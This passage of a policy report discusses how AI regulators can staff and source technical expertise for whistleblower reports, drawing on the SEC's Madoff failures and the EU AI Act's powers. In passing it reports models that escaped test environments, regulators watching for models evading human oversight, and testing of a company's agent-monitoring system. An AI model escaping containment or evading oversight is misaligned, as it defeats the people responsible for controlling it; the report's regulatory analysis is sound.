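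Two other SEC teams, in different offices, had examined Madoff's firm in 2004 and 2005, prompted by a hedge fund manager's complaint and by the internal emails. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that neither team had the expertise to recognise signs of fraud and that the examinations office had no formal procedure for handling tips. One team believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that had placed their clients' money with Madoff. The two examinations were nearly identical, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it.

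At the Senate hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 111-368*), Senator Charles Schumer said that a 15-year-old given the case as homework would have known to check Madoff's story with someone else. Markopolos blamed a lack of training in fraud examination and a reward system that he said depended on how many examinations SEC examiners conducted. Robert Khuzami, who had recently taken over the enforcement division, cited inexperience, a failure to seek advice from competent people, possible personality conflicts and weak supervision. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that a financial or other improper connection with Madoff had influenced the staff.

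Schumer was right that the missing check was simple. But staff who thought the complaint was implausible had little reason to insist on it, and a specialist would probably have told them that an answer of "no options" nearly proved fraud. Expertise would therefore have helped most when the staff were deciding what to investigate. It would not have made anyone send the letter to Europe, because that required a supervisor who followed up on unfinished work.

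An AI authority needs the same habit of independent checking. If the company in the invented case says that an outside firm tested version 2, the authority should ask that firm for the test date and results instead of accepting the company's copy.

A poor investigation can also do more harm than none. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. An AI company could similarly present a closed inquiry as evidence that its model is safe, even if none of the investigators understood the test results.

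### What the SEC changed

*Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme* (Khuzami and Walsh, 2009) describes reforms then under way in the SEC's enforcement division. The division was creating five national units for complicated subjects: asset management, market abuse, new financial products, foreign bribery and municipal securities. It planned to use about 7 of 23 newly funded positions for specialists with practical market experience. It was also building a searchable database of employees' skills, so that an investigator with a question about options could find a colleague who had traded them.

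The database was a cheap reform that any authority could copy. Khuzami's remark about not seeking advice suggests that others at the SEC may already have had some of the missing knowledge. In *Program Improvements Needed Within the Division of Enforcement* (2009), the SEC's Inspector General recommended written guidance on each type of complaint, including whom to consult in other offices.

Kotz was also considering a rule that somebody experienced in the subject must review a tip before the SEC decides to take no further action on it. Specialists would then have to read only the technical reports that the SEC was about to drop. The SEC could not have given every report to an expert, because it was receiving more than 700,000 tips, complaints and referrals a year, a count that covers much more than whistleblower tips.

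The Inspector General's office made 37 recommendations for the examiners, and the examinations office accepted them all. They included vetting tips within 30 days, starting any resulting examination within 60 days, and having half the staff earn a relevant industry certification within three years. Another recommendation was to test applicants with practical exercises before hiring them. An AI authority could do this by giving applicants the tester's report and two sets of evaluation results, and seeing whether they ask how many attempts each version had.

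The SEC made at least the main structural changes. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC names 6 to head new investigative units* reports that the agency appointed heads for the five units and for a new Office of Market Intelligence, which would analyse incoming tips. The SEC Historical Society's *The Enforcement Division* confirms that the units were permanent and that their staff included non-lawyers.

It is harder to say how much the specialists improved the SEC's work. Khuzami told the Senate that the agency had filed 45 actions over Ponzi schemes since January 2009, substantially more than in the same period of 2008. But the SEC had not yet appointed the heads of the new units, and Markopolos said at the same hearing that the past year had helped to collapse many such schemes. The increase may have been due more to the financial crisis and the agency's embarrassment than to new skills.

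### The skills an AI report needs

An options specialist could have assessed most of Markopolos's complaint alone, but assessing a whistleblower report about AI often takes several kinds of knowledge. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications from technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals to help enforce the AI Act. The technology profile has ten sub-profiles, and several match the needs of the invented case.

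| Skill | Task in the invented case | Closest profile in the Commission's call |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Judge whether the result for version 1 still applies to version 2, and repeat the test if necessary | AI safety specialist |
| Biology | Judge whether version 2 gives expert-level help with a weapon | AI risk-area specialist |
| Security | Arrange safe access to the model and check whether anyone altered the test records | AI security specialist |
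| Investigation | Establish who knew that the test was missing, and when | AI audit and compliance specialist, or legal officer |
| Law | Decide which rule the published report may have broken and which powers to use | Legal officer |

Which specialist leads depends on the case. The model evaluator would lead on the missing test. If the report were about stolen model weights, the security specialist would lead and the biologist might never see it.

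The call is least clear about the biology role. A risk-area specialist must understand AI and have expertise in at least one of several dangers, and the Commission counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one danger. It could therefore hire a nuclear physicist for the post and still have nobody who could tell whether a model had corrected a mistake in a laboratory procedure. A manager who wants to know whether the office can assess the tester's report should ask what fields the specialists work in.

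Investigators and lawyers need different experience from technical staff. The Commission asks legal officers for at least two or three years of relevant work, depending on their degree, including hands-on experience of compliance assessments, audits or investigations. Someone who has questioned a company before will know to secure the test records before asking managers why a test is missing, whereas an evaluator without that experience might ask the managers first.

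The specialists must also explain their conclusions to one another. If the evaluator writes that the two scores "are not comparable under matched elicitation", the lawyer still does not know whether the company misled its readers. The evaluator would help more by writing that the company gave version 1 fewer attempts, so the published score probably understates what the model can do. The Commission asks its technical applicants to be able to explain complex ideas clearly.

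None of the four profiles mentions whistleblower reports. The operations specialists' tasks include "triaging incoming communications" as part of supervising AI companies, and an understanding of AI technology is helpful but not required for the job. Those communications may not include whistleblower reports, since the whistleblower channel has its own staff. If operations staff did sort reports, they would need a rule like the one Kotz considered.

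### What the AI Office's staff numbers show

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 work in its safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reports the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

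Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a total of 71 people in the two units most concerned with enforcement, the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. The Commission expects about 40 more contract posts across both units during 2027. If it filled them all and nobody left, the two units would have about 111 people, an increase of more than half. But the posts depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's next long-term budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

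The total of 140 is little guide to who could assess the tester's report, because the office also has to promote AI development in Europe. The figure for the safety unit is more useful, but "most" of 40 people could mean anywhere from 21 to 39. A cybersecurity expert could judge a report about a model that breaks into computer systems, but would probably need help with one about biological weapons.

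Even the right specialists may not have time to assess reports, because the Commission's technology specialists may also design evaluation methods, monitor the market and deal with companies and member states. If an office has six model evaluators and each can spare half a day a week for reports, it has the equivalent of about half a full-time employee for that work. The Office could show how much capacity it has by publishing, without naming anyone, how many people in each specialism assess reports and roughly how much of their time it reserves for this.

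Outside estimates suggest that the enforcement staff are too few. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain reached this number, so it is better treated as a campaigner's target than as a measurement of workload. The 160 figure is also hard to compare with the 71 current staff, since the compliance unit may spend some time on other parts of the AI Act. Pour Demain's head of AI policy, Abra Ganz, co-wrote the guide to AI whistleblowing law.

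Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier asked for at least 200 people in the two units. That figure and the figure of 71 both cover supervision as a whole. An office with 71 people could assess whistleblower reports better than one with 200 if the larger office assigned nobody to them.

### The vacancies of 2025

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office had more than 125 staff but no head for its safety unit. It also had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. According to Politis, the Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, as chief scientific adviser, which is probably the same post. The Transformer article is too old to show whether the safety unit still lacks a head.

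In 2025 the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. Virkkunen's later figure of "more than 140" suggests it fell short, either because it hired fewer people than planned or because others left. At least two employees moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

The office did attract some strong specialists in this period. The first member of the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. A regulator can therefore recruit such people despite the obstacles, but probably not quickly or in large numbers.

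### The UK institute's technical staff

The AI Security Institute is a UK government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. In August 2025 it had about 250 employees, of whom about 90 were technical. These figures are more than a year old, but they are another example of how total headcount can be a poor guide to the number of technical staff.

The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like a startup, free of much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute could pay more than typical civil service salaries and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

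The institute is not a regulator, and in 2025 the UK had no equivalent of the AI Act for it to enforce. Its specialists could probably explain why the old result does not apply to version 2, but they could not order the company to hand over the test records. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand records and fine a company that refuses. An authority that assesses reports needs specialists like the institute's as well as powers like the AI Office's.

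A country with a technical institute could lend its specialists to the regulator. This would be quicker than building a second team, and evaluators could continue the research that keeps their skills current. However, companies cooperate with the institute voluntarily and may share less if its staff also help to investigate them. The government could reduce this risk by seconding people to the regulator for a fixed period, during which they do no work for the institute.

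### Obstacles to recruitment

#### Pay

The AI Office's advertised salaries in 2025 ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, an AI developer, roughly half of it in equity. That figure may be inaccurate, but even half that amount would be far above the AI Office's range.

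The SEC found it easier to hire specialists after the Madoff scandal. It received over 380 applications for six specialist examiner posts, and Khuzami and Walsh acknowledged that market conditions helped. The financial crisis had put many experienced people out of work. An AI authority that recruits while companies are competing for the same people cannot expect a similar response.

Paying higher salaries, as the UK institute does, is the most direct remedy, though a government cannot match the industry's best-paid jobs. It can compete better for people who care about the work itself or who compare the salary with a university's. It can also train evaluators, since someone with a good background in statistics and software could learn to assess many reports without having built a frontier model.

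#### Citizenship

The Commission requires EU citizenship, thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. An Indian or American evaluator who has worked in Paris for ten years is ineligible without EU citizenship. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality is very small. Many of them move to the United States or prefer cities other than Brussels. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said there is an implicit political wish for a mix of nationalities among the staff, which narrows the choice further.

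One argument for a citizenship rule is that the specialists may see dangerous test results and company secrets. Individual security checks would address this concern more precisely, and the UK institute recruits much more widely even though it also works on sensitive subjects. The EU could also make exceptions to the rule for scarce specialisms.

#### Slow hiring

In 2025, recruitment to the AI Office took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The Commission now keeps a database of people who have expressed interest and searches it whenever a post becomes vacant, instead of advertising each post separately.

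But the database may not shorten candidates' wait. The July 2026 call closed on 8 September 2026, and the posts may open at any time during 2027, so someone who applied on the last day could wait more than 15 months. A candidate may also have to pass a standard multiple-choice test before the Commission can hire them. Good specialists will often have found other work by then. The Commission could let candidates take the test at once and tell them regularly whether a suitable post is likely.

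#### Short contracts

The new posts begin with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. A biologist with a permanent university job takes a considerable risk by leaving it for one guaranteed year. An investigation that starts in a specialist's ninth month may also outlast the contract, leaving a replacement to learn the case from the files.

Short contracts let the authority regularly bring in people with recent experience, which is an advantage in a field that changes this fast. A reasonable arrangement would be a small permanent group that keeps the knowledge of past cases, joined by specialists on three- or four-year contracts. If the budget allows only one-year contracts, the authority should at least decide on extensions before its staff start looking for other jobs.

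#### Conflicts of interest

The people who best understand a company's evaluations have often worked there, and some still own its shares. The Commission says in the call that its conflict-of-interest rules apply to the posts, but does not describe the rules there. For whistleblower cases, an authority should ask about past employers, shares, close friends in the industry and any job offers. Job offers deserve particular attention because the contracts are short, and a specialist who hopes to work for a company next year may hesitate to write that its safety report was misleading.

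A former employee of the company is also a risk to the whistleblower, because they may recognise her from her phrasing or from a detail that the intake staff left in. They should therefore never see the report, rather than see it and then step aside.

This precaution can leave a small team with nobody to assess the report, for example if the authority has two model evaluators and both came from the company in question. To avoid this, the authority could hire evaluators from different companies, or include at least one from a university or a public institute.

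### How many people an authority needs

For a first estimate, suppose that an authority receives 300 reports a year and sends 60 for technical assessment, as in the earlier example with specialist readers, and that it investigates six.

| Task | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Technical assessment | 60 | 25 | 1,500 |
| Investigation | 6 | 600 | 3,600 |
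| Total | | | 5,700 |

If one person has 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, the authority needs 5,700 ÷ 1,500 = 3.8 full-time staff. The first reading takes 0.4 of a post, so a team of three could easily read every report. Investigations are 2% of the cases but take 63% of the hours.

The estimate therefore depends mainly on how many investigations the authority opens. With 12 instead of six, the total rises to 9,300 hours, or 6.2 staff. With six, doubling the time for the first reading would add only 600 hours, bringing the total to 4.2 staff. A manager who plans from the number of reports alone could badly misjudge how many staff are needed.

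The length of an investigation is just as uncertain. Kotz's inquiry into the SEC took about eight and a half months. He named five investigators besides himself, who with their assistants and consultants searched some 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. If those five worked on the inquiry full time, they spent about 5,300 hours, nearly as many as the invented authority has for the whole year. Most AI cases should be smaller, but if one of the six investigations grew to this size, the authority would need about seven people instead of four.

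Reports can also arrive in surges that the annual average doesn't show. A team of 3.8 people has about 475 hours in a month. If a company releases a troubling model and 20 employees send reports that each need a technical assessment, those assessments take 500 hours. Even if the team stopped every investigation for a month, it would not finish them. It could assess overlapping reports together, but it would first have to read them closely enough to know that they overlap.

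The average also treats everyone's hours as interchangeable. Suppose six of the 60 assessments need a biologist for ten hours each, and one investigation needs a biologist for 100 hours. That is 160 hours, about a tenth of a full-time post. The authority could not count on a biologist employed for so few hours to be available when an urgent report arrives. It could instead hire a full-time biologist who spends most of the year on other work, such as designing evaluations, or arrange for an outside biologist to be on call.

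Absences have a similar effect. With a single model evaluator, technical assessment stops whenever that person is ill, on holiday or excluded because of a former employer. For the workload in the example, a more realistic team would have six people instead of four: two model evaluators, a security specialist, two investigators and a lawyer, with access to a biologist. The team needs this many people although the calculation suggests that two of them would have time to spare in an average month.

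This problem is worse for smaller authorities. An authority with a tenth of the workload would need 570 hours a year, less than half a post, but it could still receive a report that requires all five skills. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI disclosures, including attorneys general, to have technical expertise or "ready access" to it. Access is more practical for a small agency. Its first hire should be someone with broad technical knowledge who can recognise a serious report, ask the right follow-up questions and identify which specialist to call.

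Such an agency could share specialists with others. In California, for example, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services could pay for one team of evaluators, if the law lets both see the reports. In the EU, the AI Office's technology specialists may take part in joint investigations with member states, so a national authority could borrow expertise for a large case. The authority would still need someone on its own staff who can recognize a large case.

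## Consulting outside experts without exposing the source

An official at the AI Office who needs a biologist's help with the tester's report could ask the biologist a general question, show them the report, or ask them to test version 2 of the model. A general question reveals very little. Showing the report puts the tester's identity at risk, and the company would learn from a test that the Office is examining its model.

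### The authority each step needs

An official can ask a professor when a developer should repeat a biological-weapons evaluation, just as a journalist can. The official needs no special legal power to do this as long as the question contains nothing confidential.

The official needs a firmer legal basis for showing someone the report. Article 16 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive lets an authority reveal a whistleblower's identity only to the staff it has authorised to receive or follow up reports, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. The same limit covers any information that someone could use to deduce the whistleblower's identity. An outside biologist probably doesn't count as authorised staff, so the official should get the tester's explicit consent or remove everything that could identify her. Even when the law requires disclosure without consent, the authority must normally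 warn the whistleblower first. The report may also contain trade secrets, so the biologist should sign a confidentiality agreement before reading it.

Anyone can try the public version of a model, but its safeguards may hide what it can do. If version 2 refuses every question about pathogens, a public test won't show how much the model would help someone who got round the refusals. The expert would want a version without those safeguards, which normally only the company can supply. The authority therefore needs either the company's agreement or a power to compel access.

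### What the AI Act provides

Six articles of the AI Act bear on outside expertise. All of them could help after a whistleblower report.

| Article | What it allows | Possible use in the tester's case | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | The AI Office can get advice from a scientific panel | Ask when a developer should repeat a test | The panel suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic |
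| 69 | National authorities can ask for the panel's experts | The same, if a national authority has the case | None |
| 84 | Testing support structures can give technical advice to authorities | Ask how to test version 2 | None |
| 90 | The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a risk | Warn the Office if the panel itself learns of the danger | None |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information | Obtain the test records | Requests in August and November 2026 |
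| 92 | The Office can evaluate a model, if necessary through outside experts | Repeat the biological evaluation on version 2 | None |

No public record connects any of these uses to a whistleblower. The lack of a record is weak evidence that no whistleblower report was involved, because the Commission would have good reason to hide the connection.

The Commission used Article 91 first. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar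 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

The scientific panel contributed questions to the November requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the breach affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. The same arrangement would suit a whistleblower case, because an expert can suggest what to ask a company about its biological evaluations without knowing that anyone has reported one missing.

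The Commission's obvious next step is to conduct evaluations under Article 92. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urges the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their evaluation results, which is the problem in the tester's case.

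### Sending an expert to test the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. If the tester had evidence that version 2 was already giving dangerous help, the Office could investigate that risk without requesting the records first.

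In both cases the Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Office should describe the risk to the Board without mentioning a report, because every national representative who learns of a source could reveal that one exists.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including the source code, the model's weights and the systems that run it. Outside evaluators usually get far less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that most have tested models through an external interface, which shows little about how the company uses and controls the models internally. Even the evaluators who spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident could not query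 the model involved.

The regulation also lets the Commission require the company to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, if the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. This could protect the tester. Suppose she reported that the company gave version 1 only one attempt at each task. The evaluators would want to run the tasks once and then ten times, and a manager who saw that pattern in the logs might guess what the Office had heard.

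But the company will know an evaluation is taking place, and the Commission's request for access must state its purpose and reasons. The Office could write that it is checking whether the company has met its duty to evaluate the model. It should not write that it has reason to believe no evaluation of version 2 exists.

The Commission can find experts in three ways. It can select them through a public call, which may produce a standing list for later cases. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire someone under the EU's procurement rules. Panel members are probably the quickest choice, because the Commission has already checked their qualifications and interests.

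If a release is only days away, even a quick evaluation may come too late. The Commission can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act. A specialist's opinion on the company's records could support such an order before anyone has tested the model.

### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the maximum, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. Most work at universities, and the others work at public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

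*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets the panel's rules. For most tasks, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The AI Office could therefore get a panel opinion on an edited version of the tester's report by showing it to three people.

An alert under Article 90 would involve far more people. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members must vote for it, and they would reasonably want to see the evidence. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. If the panel wants the Commission to demand documents from a company, a third of the members, or 20, must authorise the rapporteur to make the request, and the Office again has two weeks to respond. An office that already has a whistleblower's report can use its own powers without these votes, so the alert is more useful when panel members discover a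 risk through their own research.

An insider would do better to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool than to write directly to one of the panel's members, whose names are public. Writing to a member would be risky because the panel's rules do not set up a channel for reports, and a law that protects reports to an authority may not cover a letter to a professor who advises one.

National authorities can also ask for the panel's help with their own cases. They must explain why the help is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request. The Office may refuse if the panel is too busy. An authority with an urgent report therefore shouldn't depend on this route alone.

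The panel's main strength is its breadth. According to the European Commission, its members cover subjects including capability evaluation, cyberattacks, companies' security and the measurement of computing power. The panel's discussions in November included its first work on biological and other weapons risks.

Some critics feared that national quotas would reduce the panel's expertise. At least four fifths of its members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have at least one member if a qualified person applies and the panel can still cover the necessary subjects. No country may have more than three. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models. The Commission's list includes 11 members with other nationalities,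 one fewer than the maximum of 12. The quota may therefore have kept out some specialists from the United States or the United Kingdom, although the list doesn't show whether better candidates applied.

The Act's other source of advice is less developed. *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate one or more testing support structures, which also give independent technical advice to the Commission, the Board and national authorities. The Commission also plans a dedicated EU capacity for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of advanced models and expects it to be ready in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. That capacity could help with a report about hacking, but probably not with one about biology.

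### What California's Attorney General can do

Unlike Article 92, SB 53 neither provides for the state to appoint experts to evaluate a model nor requires a company to give them access.

The Attorney General has general investigative powers under California's Government Code, including the power to subpoena records and witnesses. These could serve much of the same purpose as Article 91. With the test dates, the version numbers and the testers' sworn answers, the Attorney General could probably establish, without a new test, whether the company misled its readers. If the case depended on how dangerous version 2 is, the state would need access to the model. It could ask the company for access, or sue and ask the court to order an inspection. A lawsuit could take many months, and the company would probably resist handing over anything as valuable as the model's weights.

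The Attorney General would have to get expert advice through contracts or from other public bodies, such as the Office of Emergency Services or a state university. A contract works well for a general question. If the expert will see a report, the contract should forbid copying, require the return of all records and ban any contact with the company. It should also cover disputes over public records, because an expert's notes about a report may be less clearly exempt from disclosure than the report itself.

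An audit required by another state may also help. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. California could ask for the audit report if the same company has to comply in both states. The company selects and pays the auditor, so the audit can't replace the Attorney General's own expert, but the report could show which tests the auditor saw.

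### How a technical detail identifies someone

Removing the tester's name from her report does little to protect her if the report describes something that only five people know. A combination of details can also identify her. Suppose 40 employees know how version 2 scored on the company's in-house biology test, 15 know that version 1 had one attempt at each task, and five can open the folder where a biological evaluation of version 2 should be. A document that mentions all three facts must come from someone in all three groups, which leaves at most five people. If one of them wrote the misleading report and two were on leave, the company has two suspects.

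A company can treat an employee badly on suspicion alone. If it suspects two people, both may lose access to sensitive projects, even though one of them had nothing to do with the report.

An outside expert can cause this without meaning to. A biologist who reads about the single attempt may find it odd and ask a friend at the company whether that is normal practice. The friend mentions the conversation to a manager, who then knows that somebody has been talking about the number of attempts. So even an expert who receives only a general question should agree not to discuss it with anyone in the industry.

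The panel's duty to be transparent could also expose a source, because the Commission must publish the panel's opinions. The exceptions cover confidential business information, trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but not a source's identity. Panel members have a separate duty of confidentiality, which should prevent the worst disclosures, but the Office should still word its question so that publishing the answer would not reveal the source.

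Routine supervision is a good way to hide the source. The August requests already covered outside evaluations. If the AI Office regularly asked every large developer for the date and version of each dangerous-capability test, it could find the gap at the tester's company without revealing that it knew where to look. It would have to start before it had a source to protect, because the company would not believe a new request was routine if it arrived a week after the tester complained to her manager.

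### Turning the report into a question

Unlike the tester when she sought independent advice, the official holds the records, can consult colleagues who have read them, and can compare the expert's answer with the full facts. The expert therefore needs only enough detail to explain the principle.

| Detail in the report | What the expert receives | What the expert can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|
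| The records contain no biological evaluation of version 2 | "Assume that the developer has not repeated the test" | Whether the test is really missing |
| Version 1 solved 20 of 100 tasks with one attempt each | "The developer allowed very few attempts" | How far the old score understates what the model could do |
| The in-house biology score rose from 61% to 68% | "The score on a general biology test rose" | Whether the in-house test measures skills that matter for weapons |
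| The further training used scientific problem-solving | "The developer trained the model further on science" | Whether the training data included laboratory procedures |

From this the official could write this question: "A developer evaluates whether a model can help with biological weapons, allowing very few attempts at each task. It then trains the model further on science, and the model's score on a general biology test rises. Would you distrust the result of the weapons evaluation if the score rose by less than 5 percentage points, by 5 to 10 points, or by more than 10 points? Please answer for each range."

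The official hides the real figure by asking for three answers. The expert might reply that a rise of less than 5 points is probably unimportant, that a rise of 5 to 10 points calls for a new test, and that the developer should have allowed more attempts in any case. The score rose by 7 points, so the official uses the second answer and learns that the tester's concern is reasonable.

The expert has not established that version 2 is dangerous or that the company misled anyone. The expert also cannot notice a problem that the official left out, such as correct answers that the testers marked as wrong. Someone on the authority's staff should therefore look through the records before the official sends the question. If nobody there can do so, and the possible harm is serious, it is probably worth asking the tester for permission to show the records to one carefully chosen expert.

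When the authority asks for this permission, it should name the type of expert, list the passages they would see and explain that the tester may refuse without the authority dropping her case. "May we share your report with experts?" is too vague, because it could mean one biologist or the whole panel. The tester is the best judge of what her colleagues know, so once she knows which passages would be shared, she can point out that only two people know a certain number and ask the authority to remove it.

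### When the company can see the file

If the Commission moves towards fining the company, the company gains a right to see the evidence. Under the rules on evaluations and fines, it receives every document that the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A limited number of outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they may not share what they read. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm to the person who supplied it would outweigh the company's need to see it.

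These rules contain no special provision for whistleblowers, and two of them could cause whistleblowers trouble. People who voluntarily give the Commission documents for such proceedings are taken to agree that the company's side may get access to those documents. If the Commission decides it may disclose something a person has called confidential, that person has one week to object. An anonymous whistleblower who checks the secure inbox every two weeks could miss the deadline.

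The Office could reduce both problems by using the reporting form to explain the rules on access and let whistleblowers mark the passages that might identify them. It could also treat every anonymous source as having objected in advance. The confidentiality standards the Office has accepted should weigh heavily in any decision to withhold a document, but it would be better if the Commission wrote this into the rules.

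The Office can also protect the tester by not using her documents as evidence. Once it knows from her report where to look, it can obtain the company's own copies of the test records under Article 91 and cite those in its findings instead.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about frontier models often have some connection with the companies that make them. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, is an example of how hard these connections are to avoid. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks testing the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission has also hired METR, among other specialists, to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human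 oversight. These connections are not improper, and METR's advice is valuable partly because its staff have seen how the companies work.

Under the EU's rules for outside evaluators, the Commission would still have to consider METR's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months before appointing it to evaluate an Anthropic or OpenAI model. It would also have to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources. An agreement that gives evaluators access to a company's systems could well count as such a contract. The Commission only has to take these contracts into account, so it can judge how much a short, unpaid or public-interest assignment matters.

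During their term, members of the scientific panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including the circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the final rules on conflicts of interest differed significantly from an earlier draft.

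ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that managing such conflicts is impossible, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academic research. It also warns that companies will successfully challenge decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial, which is a strong practical reason for strict rules. But the argument about funding is too broad. If any indirect industry funding disqualified an expert, an authority might find very few people who could assess a frontier model, and companies would then face less scrutiny.

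The EU rules cover experts' future jobs less thoroughly than their past ones. Neither set of rules imposes a waiting period before the Commission's experts may join a company they have assessed. But outside experts who see the Commission's file on a company's behalf must tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or a competitor in the three years after the investigation. The Commission should require at least the same disclosure from its own experts.

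An evaluator may also depend on a company for future access. A small evaluation firm that helps the AI Office with a case against its most important client could lose that client. Ganz and Koch want whistleblower laws to protect people who assist an investigation, which they say matters especially for evaluation organisations. Such a law could stop a company from openly punishing the firm, but it would be hard to prove why the company didn't renew a contract.

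#### Four remedies compared

The easiest way to deal with experts' conflicts of interest is to have them disclose their ties. Others can then object, and the authority can read a biased expert's advice with more caution. The authority should collect the declaration before it reveals which company the case concerns, for example by asking about ties to all the large developers.

Recusal, in which the expert steps aside, removes the conflict from that case. It works well if the authority has replacements. The Commission can usually find someone, because its panel has 60 members and a typical task has three places, but it has far fewer people to choose from on a rare subject. If only four members understood biological evaluations and three had links to the company, recusal would leave one person, whose opinion nobody could check.

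A standing panel saves time because the authority can examine members' interests before a case arises. But companies know who the members are and can invite them to conferences, fund their laboratories or offer them jobs after their term. Members should therefore update their declarations of interests for each case, as well as when their circumstances change.

A government institute pays its own specialists, which removes the most direct financial tie to AI companies. The institute may still be reluctant to upset companies whose voluntary cooperation it needs, but it is the best place to run tests that need secure computers and a permanent team, since an individual professor can rarely provide either.

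The strictness of conflict-of-interest rules should depend on the expert's task. A shareholder in the company could still explain, in general terms, how testers choose the number of attempts, provided the authority knows about the shares and also asks someone else. The shareholder should not see the report. For an evaluation that might lead to a fine, the authority needs an expert whose independence would survive a challenge in court, even if another expert knows slightly more about the model.

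Under the EU rules, a provider may also send the Commission reasoned objections to an evaluator's qualifications or independence. The Commission can dismiss the evaluator if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the person doesn't meet the criteria. This high threshold is sensible, because a company could otherwise delay an evaluation by objecting to every capable expert in turn.

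### Outside experts or permanent staff

| | Outside experts | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours if the authority has already vetted them, otherwise often weeks | Usually the same day |
| Cost | Lower for rare subjects | Lower for regular work |
| Secrecy | More people know, and the authority supervises them less closely | Fewer people know, and they work under the authority's own rules |
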